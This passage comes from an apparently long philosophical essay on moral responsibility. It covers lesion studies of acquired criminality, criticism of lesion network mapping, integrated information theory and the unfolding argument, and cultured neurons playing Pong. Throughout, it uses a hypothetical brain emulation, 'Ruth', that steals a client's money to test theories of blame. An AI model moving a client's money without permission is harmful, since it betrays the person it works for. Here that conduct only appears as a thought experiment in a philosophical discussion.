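None of this makes Parks responsible. The selfish man could have brought the relevant facts to mind if he had had better values, whereas Parks presumably had good values but could not bring them to bear on anything. One can therefore reject Levy's more ambitious claim and keep his explanation of the sleepwalker. On this reading, an agent can be responsible without broadcasting every attitude behind an act, but its brain has to be in a state in which its values could change what it does.

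### Crimes that begin after a brain injury

Parks was back to normal when he woke up, but a brain injury can change someone permanently. Darby, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, searched the medical literature for people who had committed crimes and had a brain lesion (an area of damage) that showed clearly enough on a published scan to trace. They found 40. In 17 of these cases, the timing suggested that the lesion had contributed to the crimes, because the patient either had no record of criminal behaviour before it or stopped offending after doctors treated it. Twelve of the 17 had committed violent crimes, and the rest crimes such as fraud or theft.

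Nine of the lesions were in the middle or on the underside of the frontal lobes and others were in the temporal lobes, but no region was damaged in all 17 patients. Darby and his colleagues wanted to know whether the damaged places had anything else in common, so they used *lesion network mapping*. They traced each lesion onto a standard picture of the brain. Then they used scans of 1,000 healthy people's brain activity at rest to calculate which other regions' activity tended to rise and fall with activity at the lesion's location. This gave a map of the regions that the lesion might have disturbed from a distance. Finally, they laid the 17 maps on top of one another.

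In these maps, two regions count as "connected" if their activity is correlated, even if no nerve fibre runs between them. The fruit fly's connectome, by contrast, records actual synapses.

All 17 lesion sites were connected, in this sense, to the underside of the frontal lobes and the front of the temporal lobes. The maps overlapped with regions that become active when healthy people make moral decisions, weigh up rewards or work out what others are thinking. They did not overlap in the same way with regions linked to empathy or to cognitive control, the ability to keep behaviour in line with a goal. When Darby and colleagues repeated the analysis on the other 23 cases, they got nearly the same result.

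However, the researchers didn't scan the patients' brain activity or test their moral decisions. As they acknowledge, nobody knows whether the distant regions were working badly in these patients or whether their moral decision-making was abnormal. The sample was also small and came entirely from published case reports. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that doctors tend to write up such a case only when they find a lesion that seems to explain the behaviour.

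In *White matter disconnection in acquired criminality* (2025), Kletenik, Filley and colleagues looked for damage to white matter, the bundles of long nerve fibres that connect brain regions. They focused on the *uncinate fasciculus*, which runs between the front of the temporal lobe, including the amygdala, and the underside of the frontal lobe. It links areas that deal with emotion to areas that deal with decisions. They too studied 17 people who had begun to offend after a lesion, probably largely the same people as before, since Darby and Fox worked on both studies. The researchers compared this group with 706 patients whose lesions had caused other symptoms, such as memory loss or depression.

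*Brain injuries linked to criminal behavior highlight importance of white matter tract* (Dolan, 2025) reports that 71 per cent of the offenders' lesions touched the right uncinate fasciculus, compared with 14 per cent of the others. The team then checked 68 bundles from a brain atlas, followed by all the connections they could map, without choosing any in advance. The right uncinate fasciculus had the strongest association with crime in both analyses.

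A third study, *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression finds two distinct network injury patterns* (Miller, Lu and colleagues, 2026), examined aggression in general. The team collected 61 cases of people who had become aggressive or irritable after a lesion and compared them with 716 lesions that had caused other symptoms. The maps for the 61 lesions agreed rather poorly, so the team sorted them by similarity and found two groups. In one group, 14 lesions were connected to regions involved in motivation. The other 47 were connected to regions involved in holding back impulses, and their map looked much like the earlier one for criminal behaviour.

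The case reports don't show that these are two different ways of losing control. Two of the researchers read the descriptions without knowing which group each patient belonged to, and they found no clear pattern in behaviour that separated the groups. Five of the 14 patients and 25 of the 47 had a record of crime, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small. The study also doesn't independently confirm the earlier results, because 29 of its patients were in Darby and colleagues' sample. Miller and colleagues included 11 of the 61 patients because their crimes were violent, although the original reports didn't describe these patients' behaviour.

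The studies also differ on whether the side of the brain matters. Kletenik and his colleagues emphasise the right side, whereas the lesions in the aggression study were on the right in 19 cases, on the left in 17 and on both sides in 25. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy*, a survey of earlier cases, found that antisocial changes in men were more common after damage to the right side or to both, while most of the women had damage on both sides. These results could all be true, since aggression isn't the same as crime and damage to both sides includes the right, but they don't yet point to a single connection that keeps people law-abiding.

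### Do the maps look alike whatever the symptom?

In January 2026, Martijn van den Heuvel and his colleagues argued in *Nature Neuroscience* that lesion network mapping produces nearly the same map for almost any condition. They blame this on the use of one reference set of healthy brains for every map, as *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* reports (Askham, 2026).

Well-connected parts of the brain may turn up on a map of "criminal" lesions simply because they are connected to so much else. Similarly, if someone picked 17 airports where the staff were on strike and overlaid maps of their direct flights, large hubs like Heathrow would appear on most of the maps. This wouldn't show that Heathrow causes strikes, because it would also appear if the airports were picked at random.

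Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, who use the method widely, reply that careful studies already deal with this. Such studies compare lesions that cause one symptom with lesions that cause others, and count only the connections that are stronger in the first set. This is like asking whether airports with strikes have more flights to Heathrow than other airports do. Van den Heuvel doubts that extra tests can fix a method that draws every map from the same source. František Váša, a neuroscientist at King's College London who took no part in either study, told Askham that the truth was "somewhere in between". He also mentioned a 2020 study in which the method failed to predict how strokes had affected patients' behaviour.

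Darby and colleagues made a comparison of this kind, with 63 lesions that had caused four other conditions, and Miller and colleagues made a much larger one. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to the claim that all 17 lesions belong to one network, since a shared hub could produce that result by itself. It applies less to the finding that the offenders' lesions differ from other people's. It affects the figures of 71 and 14 per cent least, because they depend on where the lesions physically were.

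*The origins of evil* (Dugré and Potvin, 2022) reanalysed the 17 original lesions using 143 studies that scanned antisocial people's brains during various tasks, rather than scans of healthy people at rest. No region appeared on more than five of the 17 maps. The regions that did overlap had more to do with recognising emotion in faces than with moral decisions, and the lesions fell into four groups. Those groups may not hold up, because the study used a lenient statistical threshold. Still, whether the 17 offenders seem to share one damaged network depends a good deal on the method used.

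### What a missing connection shows

Even if the finding about the right uncinate fasciculus is correct, it doesn't follow that a patient who lacks this connection has an excuse. Of the 17 offenders in the study, 12 (71 per cent) had damage to it, so five had begun to offend without such damage. In the comparison group of 706 people, about 99 (14 per cent) had the damage and developed some other symptom. We can't tell from these numbers how likely someone with the damage is to commit a crime, because the researchers chose how many people to put in each group. But Filley (2026), in *Certain Brain Injuries May Be Linked to Violent Crime*, says that many people with the damage commit no violent crimes, and that most criminals don't have it.

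Darby and colleagues cite research on broader kinds of injury, in which about 9 per cent of patients with traumatic brain injuries, and 14 per cent of those with frontal lobe injuries, were violent or committed crimes. The figure is as high as 57 per cent for frontotemporal dementia, a disease that gradually destroys the front of the brain, but that includes shoplifting and traffic offences.

Even a strong link between brain lesions and crime would not be an excuse by itself. Being young and male makes people much more likely to commit violent crimes, but courts don't acquit young men on that basis. Every crime has causes in the criminal's brain, including the crimes everyone would blame him for. A lesion excuses someone only if it took away something that responsibility requires.

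Two studies of damage to the frontal lobes suggest what this might be. In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio described a man whose social behaviour had deteriorated badly after such damage in adulthood. He could still answer questions about social situations and their likely consequences as well as other people could. In 1999, Steven Anderson and his colleagues described two adults who had suffered similar damage as infants. Their behaviour was even worse, and they also reasoned poorly about moral questions. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the man injured as an adult could probably still recognise reasons but had trouble acting on them, while the people injured as infants may never have learned to recognise some reasons at all.

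These people would have different excuses, if they had any, but their maps might look the same. Seven of Darby's 17 patients had acquired their lesions before they were 18, and their maps didn't differ from those of the other ten. The sample is too small to prove much, but it suggests that testing a patient would reveal more about what he could understand, or could stop himself from doing, than looking at his connections would.

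Two men with identical lesions might both take money from a till. One takes it in front of the manager and two police officers, and does it again the next day after they let him go with a warning. The other waits until he is alone. The second man can evidently respond to a reason to leave the money, so he has no excuse under Fischer and Ravizza's low standard for reactivity, though his injury may reduce his blame by making honesty harder for him. A scan could support the first man's claim that he couldn't stop, especially if he had been honest before the injury, but his behaviour is the main evidence for it.

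### What courts ask

Lawyers already present brain scans as evidence. According to Filley, neurological evidence featured in 12 per cent of American murder trials between 2014 and 2024, and in 25 per cent of death-penalty trials. But the usual legal tests of insanity concern what the defendant could understand or do. The English *M'Naghten rules* of 1843, which many countries have adapted, excuse a defendant if a disease of the mind prevented him from knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong. A man would meet the first condition if such a disease made him think he was squeezing a lemon when he was strangling his neighbour.

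In 1962 the American Law Institute proposed a broader test, which also excuses a person who, because of mental disease or defect, lacks substantial capacity to "conform his conduct" to the law. The two tests correspond roughly to Fischer and Ravizza's two requirements, since the M'Naghten rules concern the ability to recognise reasons and the American test adds the ability to act on them. If the man whom Saver and Damasio described committed a crime, the older test probably wouldn't excuse him, because he would know that it was wrong, but he might have a chance under the newer one. After a jury acquitted John Hinckley of trying to assassinate President Reagan, Congress removed the self-control part of the test used in federal courts. One worry was that nobody could reliably distinguish an impulse that a defendant couldn't resist from one that he didn't resist.

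Neither test mentions a particular part of the brain, so a defendant with no visible damage can be insane, and one with a large tumour can be guilty. Fox, quoted by SciTechDaily, said his results with Darby don't settle whether patients like theirs are responsible.

Psychopaths are harder to classify. They are persistently callous and manipulative and feel little remorse, but they usually know what the law forbids. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* lists several studies in which the uncinate fasciculus was in poorer condition in psychopathic people, on the right or on both sides. But *Evaluating and reformulating the developmental taxonomic theory of antisocial behaviour* points out that some early studies found the opposite in teenagers with conduct disorder, a pattern of serious antisocial behaviour. This may be because the bundle matures unusually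 early in these teenagers.

Some philosophers, including Levy, would excuse psychopaths because, they argue, psychopaths don't really understand moral wrongness. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair reported that psychopathic offenders didn't distinguish in the normal way between moral rules, such as the rule against hitting people, and conventions, such as rules about talking in class. If psychopaths see morality as just another set of conventions, they may not recognise any moral reasons, as Fischer and Ravizza require for responsibility. But in 2012, Eyal Aharoni and his colleagues gave prisoners a list of acts, told them how many were morally wrong, and asked them to pick those out. Prisoners with high overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the others.

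Other philosophers think it hardly matters whether psychopaths grasp morality as such. A psychopath who knows that his victim is terrified, and doesn't care, shows the contempt that people resent. The American Law Institute was similarly strict, saying that an abnormality shown only by repeated crime or antisocial conduct doesn't count as a mental disease. The dispute is about what psychopaths can understand and how much understanding blame requires, and a better picture of the uncinate fasciculus wouldn't resolve it.

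### An emulation that runs asleep

Suppose engineers scan Ruth's brain and record every connection and its strength perfectly. They still have to decide how to start it. If the scan was of a preserved brain, there was no activity to record, so they must set the simulated neurons going and choose levels for the chemicals that keep a brain awake. If they choose badly, they could produce something like Parks, with Ruth's wiring, memories and skill with the accounts, but without her waking access to her values. It might move a client's money out of habit, because she has typed such transfers thousands of times. If the engineers restarted the same file with better settings and she took the money, she would be to blame.

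The psychological tests that Linssen and Koene propose wouldn't rule this out. An emulation could pass them all and run in an excusing state the next day, just as Parks could have passed them the afternoon before he killed his mother-in-law. To judge a particular theft, the operators would have to know how the program was running at the time. They could check the saved record to see whether information about the transfer had spread through the network, or rerun the minutes before the theft and tell her about the auditor. If she carried on as if she hadn't heard, and did the same when told that the client needed the money for an operation, that would be good evidence of an excuse.

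They could also delete the right uncinate fasciculus from one copy and give it the same choice a thousand times, which nobody can do with a patient. If it stole in 900 runs and the intact copy stole in 600, the missing connection would have made a difference. But the damaged copy might still stop every time it heard about the auditor, which would show that it had become less honest but kept some control over its actions.

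Someone may still be to blame for what a person or emulation does in an excusing state. A driver who knows that he is about to fall asleep is responsible for continuing to drive, even though he is unconscious when he crashes. If Ruth's emulation had asked to run overnight in a cheaper, sleep-like mode, knowing that it had moved money in that mode before, its client could fairly blame it for the request. If the operators had chosen the mode without telling the emulation, the client should complain to them.

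## The same emulation on two differently wired machines

Suppose the operators run two copies of Ruth's program, with the same settings, on different machines. One copy runs on an ordinary computer and the other on a *neuromorphic* chip, which has a separate circuit for each neuron and a physical connection for each synapse. Each copy has its own client, and at 10.07 both steal. When the clients confront them, the copies make the same excuses in the same words.

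Both copies have the same simulated wiring, but the machines running them are physically wired very differently. Integrated information theory, mentioned earlier in connection with Ruth's chips, implies that the copy on the chip could be conscious and the copy on the computer could not. The theory's leading proponents add that only conscious beings can be responsible for anything. If they are right, the forum poster was right to look for the answer in a network's topology, provided that "topology" means the physical wiring.

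### Cutting a system in two

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed the theory in 2004, and he and his colleagues have revised it several times since. They start with features they think every experience must have, rather than with the brain, and then ask what a physical system would need in order to account for those features. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) sets out the current version, which pairs five such features with five physical requirements.

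| Every experience | The system behind it |
|---|---|
| exists for whoever has it | must affect itself and be affected by itself |
| is this particular experience and no other | must, in its present state, specify a particular cause and effect |
| is a single whole | must do something as a whole that separate parts would not do |
| has definite borders | must be a definite set of parts, no more and no fewer |
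| has a structure | must have parts whose causes and effects fit together in a matching structure |

The third requirement matters most here. To check it, researchers calculate what would happen if they divided the system and replaced the signals across the division with random noise. If some division makes no difference, the system consists of two or more separate ones.

Take two units, A and B, which can each be on or off. At every step, A copies B's last state and B copies A's. If A is on and B is off, A will certainly be off and B on at the next step. Now replace the signal from A to B with a coin toss. A will still be off, but B has only an even chance of being on, so the probability of the correct next state falls from 1 to ½. We can measure the loss as p log₂(p/q), where p is the probability before the cut and q the probability after it. Here that is 1 × log₂(1/½), or 1 bit. Replacing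 the signal from B to A also loses 1 bit, so every way of dividing the pair loses something.

Suppose instead that the two units form a chain, in which A copies a switch outside the pair and B copies A. The theory measures how unified a system is by its least damaging division. Cutting the connection from A to B would still lose one bit of information, but one can also divide the pair by cutting the signals from B to A. There are no such signals, so this division loses nothing and the chain scores zero.

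The official calculation, whose result is called φₛ, or *system integrated information*, covers causes as well as effects and adjusts for the size of each cut. A feedforward network always scores zero, however large it is, because it has no backward signals and so cutting them changes nothing. In the earlier network of five dots, all the arrows led outwards from A, so it would score zero. With an extra arrow from D back to A, the loop of A, B and D could have a positive score, but C and E would remain outside it.

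Many overlapping sets of units in a brain may have a positive φₛ. Under the theory, only the set with the highest φₛ counts, and Tononi calls it a *complex*. Other complexes can exist only among the remaining units. A second quantity, Φ ("big phi"), adds up the contributions of all the causes and effects within a complex and of the relations between them. According to the theory, Φ is the amount of consciousness, and the structure formed by these causes, effects and relations is the experience itself.

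According to *Integrated information theory* (2026), the theory began with the idea that every experience is a whole and is one of a vast number of possible experiences. This fits some facts about brains. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex, but they are arranged in largely separate feedforward modules, and people can lose it without losing consciousness. During a seizure, neurons across much of the brain fire together, so the brain is highly unified but has few states available, and the patient may be unconscious. Doctors can also send a magnetic pulse into a patient's brain and measure how complex the electrical response is. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) calls this test, which the theory inspired, the most accurate clinical marker of consciousness.

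These successes support the general idea more than they support Φ. The magnetic test doesn't measure Φ, which nobody can calculate exactly for anything as large as a brain. Other theories can also explain why a conscious brain gives a complex response.

### Four units and the computer that simulates them

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied the theory to a case small enough to calculate. Their target system has four units, P, Q, R and S, which affect one another and can each be on or off. They designed a simple computer of 117 units to simulate it. Some of the computer's registers hold the current states of P, Q, R and S, and others store the rules for changing them. A selector uses both to find the next states, and a clock determines when the registers take them on. The computer needs eight updates for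 each step of the target, but the two systems go through the same sequence of states for as long as they run.

The four units form a single complex, with a high Φ for such a small system. The computer as a whole has a φₛ of exactly zero. It breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. This seems to be partly for the same reason as in the chain, since the clock controls the registers but the registers don't control the clock. Marshall and colleagues also attribute this to bottlenecks, where all the traffic passes through a few central parts.

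The team then replaced the target with four units that follow Rule 110, in which each unit's next state depends on its own state and its neighbours'. The target's causal structure changed a great deal, while the computer's stayed much the same. If the theory is right, whatever little the computer might feel does not depend on what it is simulating. Treating groups of the computer's parts as single larger units didn't change this result. The researchers argue that a computer of this design could be large enough to simulate anything, perhaps including the neurons of a human brain, and would still be split into separate systems.

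Nobody observed whether either system was conscious. The calculation only shows what follows from the theory, so it gives people who doubt the theory no reason to accept it. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Chalmers has asked why the theory should exclude ordinary computers, since it describes every system as a kind of automaton and ordinary computers can run any such automaton. The answer is that running an automaton as a program doesn't make the machine's physical parts affect one another as the automaton's parts would. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch write in *Consciousness* that a computer simulating a star doesn't bend the space around it as the star's mass does, which is much like Searle's point about the simulated rainstorm.

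Functionalists would reply to this as they did to Searle. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) criticises Tononi and Koch's verdict on simulated brains, and imagines a simulated Tononi who insists that he is conscious. The simulated Tononi would presumably also be certain that his experience exists, and build the same theory on it. If the verdict were right, he would be wrong that he is conscious, although each step of his reasoning corresponded to a step of Tononi's.

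The verdict is less certain for the neuromorphic chip than for the computer. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that an artificial brain would be conscious, as people are, if its causal structure were very similar to a natural brain's. Marshall and colleagues leave open whether real neuromorphic machines meet this condition, and propose calculating Φ for small ones to find out. They allow that such a machine might have a rich causal structure unrelated to what it simulates.

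A wiring diagram showing one circuit for each neuron wouldn't settle this. Under the theory, a larger unit such as a neuron counts only if its own parts are sufficiently unified. Each chip that replaced one of Ruth's neurons calculated what that neuron would have done. If each chip was a tiny ordinary computer inside, the theory might imply that Ruth wasn't conscious after the surgery, even though the chips were connected exactly as her neurons had been.

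### Can the computer do anything?

In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) use the theory to draw conclusions about free will and responsibility. In their view, a person must be conscious, imagine alternatives, weigh reasons, decide, and control the resulting action to act freely. A woman driving along an empty road and listening to the radio is conscious and in control of the car, but she isn't exercising free will until she wonders whether to turn left for home or right for a snack. They think it matters that she sees a choice but, unlike Kane, they don't think it matters whether chance left two futures open to her.

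They want to answer a familiar worry. If neurons cause everything that people do, there seems to be nothing left for a person's decision to cause. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Only a complex exists for itself. Everything else, such as a rock, exists only for some conscious observer.
2. The same parts can't support two such entities at once. While Ruth is awake, her experience exists for itself, so the neurons behind it don't.
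3. Only something that exists for itself can properly cause anything.
4. So Ruth, and not her neurons, causes what she decides to do, and she is responsible for it.
5. An ordinary computer isn't a complex, so it can't properly cause anything, whatever it simulates.

If this is right, the copy of Ruth on the computer didn't steal from anyone. Tononi and colleagues describe a rock crashing into an empty car as "dust causing dust", because both are collections of tiny entities that feel next to nothing. They say the same of a computer's transistors. They set aside fully neuromorphic machines here, but if the chip formed one large complex, their reasoning would make its copy of Ruth as responsible as she was.

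Step 2 is hard to believe. Surgeons who operate on the brains of awake patients have to assume that the neurons exist. Tononi and colleagues would reply that the neurons exist for the surgeon, in the same way that rocks do. But then it is unclear why neurons that exist in this way can't cause things.

Step 3 has a similar problem. They don't want people to stop saying that the rock caused the crash, so there must be an ordinary sense in which rocks cause things, and in that sense the computer caused the client's money to disappear. To "properly" cause something seems to mean causing it as a conscious being, in which case step 5 means only that the computer isn't conscious. Someone who thinks, as Semler does, that unconscious agents can do wrong could agree and still blame the copy running on the computer. The rock is also a poor comparison for her, because announcing an audit could have stopped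 the copy but not the rock.

### Unfolding a loop

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues published the *unfolding argument*, an objection to every theory that ties consciousness to physical loops. Suppose three units all affect one another. To compute their states over ten steps, an engineer could build ten rows of three units each. The first row computes the states at step one and passes them to the second row, which computes the states at step two, and so on. All the signals run forwards, and the thirty units give the same output as the original three. The original may have a high φₛ for its size, but the unfolded version has none.

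The same procedure works in principle for any looping network that runs for a limited time in separate steps. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so with one step per millisecond, unfolding a single second would take about 86 trillion units. That is impractical, but the argument only requires that unfolding be possible in principle. Scientists test theories of consciousness by what people say and do, for example by asking them to press a button when they see a face. An unfolded brain would press the button at the same moments and describe the face in the same words. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories that make consciousness depend on loops are either false or beyond the reach of science. They are false if scientists accept the unfolded brain's reports, because a system with no loops would then be conscious. If scientists reject those reports, no behaviour could ever show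 that the loops mattered.

*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) illustrated the argument with pairs of digital circuits that do the same thing, one with feedback and one without.

Tononi and his colleagues accept that such pairs exist. Koch and Tononi had already used them in *Consciousness* (2014) to argue that there can be no ultimate Turing test for consciousness, meaning no test of behaviour that settles whether something is conscious. Tononi and his colleagues answer that scientists can test the theory on humans first, by comparing waking with dreamless sleep, or the cortex with the cerebellum. People know from their own case that they are conscious, and they have good reason to trust the reports of other healthy adults, whose brains are much like theirs. If the theory does well in those tests, scientists can apply it to machines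 whose reports they have no independent reason to trust.

This is a good answer to the charge that nobody could test the theory, but it is less helpful for deciding between Ruth's two machines. Human brains have physical loops and also carry out the computation those loops make possible, and both change when someone falls into a dreamless sleep. So experiments on people may show that loops matter without showing whether a simulated loop would do just as well. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) draws the same distinction between computation and physical structure for another theory, on which consciousness requires recurrent processing. An ordinary computer can meet that requirement if it concerns the algorithm, but probably can't if it concerns physical causes.

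Other critics question the argument's assumptions. *When philosophical nuance matters* points out that Doerig and colleagues treat function as little more than inputs and outputs. Chalmers's principle, by contrast, concerns the fine-grained organisation of a system's parts, and three units that interact repeatedly are not organised like thirty that each act once. A functionalist can therefore doubt that an unfolded brain is conscious without believing anything about Φ. *Time consciousness* objects that the argument divides time into separate steps, whereas experience may be continuous.

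An unfolded Ruth who commits a theft has the responsiveness to reasons that Fischer and Ravizza require for responsibility, until she reaches her last row and stops. If the original Ruth considered the client's illness at one step and dismissed it at the next, one row of the unfolded network would represent the illness, and what that row passed on would lead to the dismissal in a later row. An email about an auditor would change what happened in the later rows, as it would have changed what the original did. This makes her different from Blockhead, the imaginary machine that looks up each movement in a spreadsheet.

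Loops matter to responsibility in practice because they let a limited number of units keep remembering and reconsidering for years. That gives builders a strong reason to include them, but it doesn't mean every blameworthy act requires a physical loop. Loops aren't sufficient for responsibility either, since the network of A and B copying each other has one, as do a fruit fly's brain and a thermostat connected to a heater.

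### The conscious grid

A more awkward consequence of the theory is that very simple things can have an enormous Φ. Aaronson argued in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014) that this refutes the theory. He considered networks of XOR gates, tiny circuits that switch on if exactly one of their two inputs is on. If the gates are connected as an *expander graph*, each has only a few connections, but dividing the network into two large parts requires cutting a great many of them. This makes the network highly integrated, though it does nothing that anybody would call intelligent. According to the theory, a big enough network of this kind would be more conscious than any human. Pautz (2018) objects more generally that the theory allows simple systems to have arbitrarily high levels of integrated information.

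Aaronson reports in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Tononi accepted the conclusion and replied that the gates don't even need to form an expander graph, because a square grid would also be conscious. A grid of n gates has a Φ of roughly √n. If a million gates are arranged in a thousand rows of a thousand, cutting the grid in half means cutting about a thousand connections, and Φ is on the order of a thousand. If the same gates stood in a single line, cutting one connection would divide them, and Φ would be tiny.

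Tononi also asked Aaronson to imagine staring at a blank wall, an experience of little more than empty space, and suggested that a grid might have a similar experience. The parts of the human cortex that he thinks are mainly responsible for consciousness are themselves arranged as stacked grids. He didn't think people's intuitions about what is conscious should count against a well-supported theory.

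In *Integrated Information Theory*, Aaronson objected that Tononi relies on such intuitions when they suit him. Tononi counts the cerebellum's low score as a success for his theory, but dismisses the intuition that a grid of gates feels nothing. The cases differ somewhat, because patients who have lost their cerebellum can tell doctors that they are still conscious. But Aaronson is right that no comparable evidence supports the claim that the grid is conscious, and a theory that makes such a surprising claim needs better evidence than one that doesn't.

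Even if the grid is conscious, it isn't responsible for anything, because it has no idea of right or wrong and can't change what it does in response to reasons. So whatever Φ measures, a high score can't be the property that step 3 of the forum argument requires, and could at most be one requirement among several.

### Testing the theory on people

The most ambitious test of the theory so far compared it with global workspace theory, the account of conscious broadcasting that Levy uses to explain sleepwalking. The results appeared in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). Supporters of both theories, including Tononi and Koch, agreed in advance on the experiment and on what would count as a failure. Researchers who favoured neither theory collected and analysed the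 data.

The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, which stayed on a screen for half a second, one second or a second and a half. They had to look out for a few particular images. Meanwhile the researchers recorded their brain activity, using brain scanners for 120 people, magnetic sensors for 102, and electrodes that doctors had already implanted in 34 patients. They tested three predictions:

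- *Where the brain holds the content of an experience.* Integrated information theory points to the back of the cortex, while global workspace theory also requires the prefrontal cortex, at the front. From the electrodes at the back, software could tell faces from objects with over 95 per cent accuracy for about as long as the image lasted. At the front it managed about 70 per cent, and only for a few tenths of a second. It could mostly not tell from the front which way a face was turned.
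- *How the brain maintains an experience.* Integrated information theory predicts activity at the back for as long as the image lasts, and the researchers found some. Global workspace theory predicts a burst at the front when the image appears and another when it vanishes. The second burst was generally missing.
- *Which regions work together.* Integrated information theory predicts that areas at the back of the cortex will stay synchronised with one another throughout. They didn't. The researchers did find synchronisation between the front and the early visual areas, as global workspace theory would suggest.

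Both theories made some correct predictions and failed on an important one. The missing synchronisation is the more relevant failure here, because in Tononi's theory the connections within the network are what make an experience. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that neither theory's central prediction was fully confirmed and that the researchers declined to name a winner. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have planned further tests in monkeys and mice, described in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

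Ferrante and colleagues point out that they tested the theories' claims about particular brain regions because the mathematics is difficult to test directly. Tononi could give up the claim about synchronisation and keep Φ. We would not have learned much about Ruth's machines if the test had confirmed that claim, either. Even if global workspace theory had failed every part of the test, it would be no more likely that an ordinary computer feels nothing.

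In September 2023, soon after the first results became public, over a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. *Integrated information theory as pseudoscience?* (2023) describes the background, including the neuroscientist Steve Fleming's worries about media coverage of the results. *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time* reports one complaint, that under the theory a grid of logic gates could be conscious while doing nothing. Tononi does hold something like this, because he thinks a neuron that could fire but doesn't still contributes to an experience. Two years later, critics published "What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?" in *Nature Neuroscience*, and Tononi and his colleagues replied there with "Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?"

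"Pseudoscience" seems too harsh for a theory whose supporters helped design a test that it partly failed. But the complaint is stronger against the claims about computers and grids, because those depend on the theory's mathematics, which no experiment has yet tested separately from the claims about the brain.

### Two thieves with the same excuses

If one copy of Ruth is to blame and the other isn't, the difference has to lie in the hardware. If their operators restarted both from 10.00 and told them about an auditor, or about the client's illness, the copies would react identically. Both recognise the same moral reasons, give them the same weight and show the client the same lack of regard. They are therefore equally responsible on Fischer and Ravizza's account, unless an agent must be conscious for a process to be its own.

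As with the switch between neurons and chips, neither copy can blame its hardware, because both deliberate in the same way. Tononi and colleagues would say that there is nobody on the computer to excuse, just as there is nobody to excuse when a rock hits a car. This would settle the matter if only a conscious being could do wrong, but the case of the unfeeling Ruth suggested otherwise.

Their view also has odd results if the operators move her between machines. Suppose she runs on the chip on Tuesday, when she decides to steal, and on the cheaper computer on Wednesday, when she makes the transfer. Tononi and colleagues trace an act back to where its causal process began, so they could blame her for a theft that started with a conscious decision on Tuesday. But if the idea first occurs to her on Wednesday, then on their view nobody stole the money. Whether anyone had wronged her client would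 depend on the operators' timetable, even though her plan, her motives and the missing sum would be the same.

The hardware could still matter to a judge who thinks thieves deserve to suffer, because if the theory is right and the chip is built the right way, only the copy on the chip can suffer. The judge couldn't find out which copy that was by questioning them, since both would beg for mercy in the same words. She could order both to repay the money without settling the question, but before imposing a punishment meant to hurt, she would need a reliable theory of consciousness and would have to know how each machine was wired.

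## Neurons in a dish and language models

Step 4 of the forum argument is that any network with the right property is a moral agent, whether or not it is a brain. Two existing kinds of network can help test this claim, because each has something in common with a brain. Scientists can grow living neurons in a dish and train them to play simple games. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, contain no living cells, but they can discuss moral reasons and sometimes change their answers when given new ones.

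### A game of Pong

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes a system called DishBrain. The team grew a thin layer of brain cells on a chip covered with tiny electrodes, which could stimulate the cells and record their activity. Some of the cells came from the brains of mouse embryos, and the team made others from human stem cells. A typical chip started with 800,000 to a million cells.

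The team connected the chip to a version of the arcade game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the cells. Which electrode pulsed indicated the ball's height, and the pulse rate, between 4 and 40 a second, indicated how far away it was. Software measured activity in other parts of the layer, moving the paddle up in response to activity in one region and down in response to activity in another. Because the team had fixed these regions in advance, the cells had to reorganise their firing to play well.

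The team used predictable and unpredictable signals as feedback because the cells couldn't be rewarded with food. After a hit, every electrode delivered the same burst for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the cells received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball restarted in a random direction. The idea came from team member Karl Friston's *free energy principle*, which holds that living systems act in ways that make their sensations less surprising. If so, the cells should learn to hit the ball because missing it leads to unpredictable stimulation.

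The main measure was the average number of hits in a rally. Over 399 sessions, the team compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen. They used three controls: chips with no cells on them, cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and a simulation in which random noise moved the paddle. Only the mouse and human cultures that received the full signals improved. The human cells did worse than the empty chips at first, but slightly better than the mouse cells by the end.

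A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback after a miss. Cultures that received noise improved. With silence instead, cultures showed no clear improvement over time, though they still did better than a third group, for which the ball simply bounced on. So to improve, the cultures needed consequences for their misses as well as information about the ball.

This is good evidence that the cultures learned something, but they didn't retain it well and seemed to start again at each new session. A neuroscientist quoted by the Science Media Centre called the work interesting and important but described what the cells did as simple circuit responses.

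### What the team meant by "sentience"

The article's title drew more criticism than the experiment. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, a letter with 30 signatories, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) objected to the claim that a single layer of neurons had shown "intelligent and sentient behavior".

In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023), the team replied that they had meant to make the word "sentience" less mysterious. They had defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Theorists who work with the free energy principle also give technical meanings to words like "surprise" and "belief". The team accepted that articles using such terms should include glossaries.

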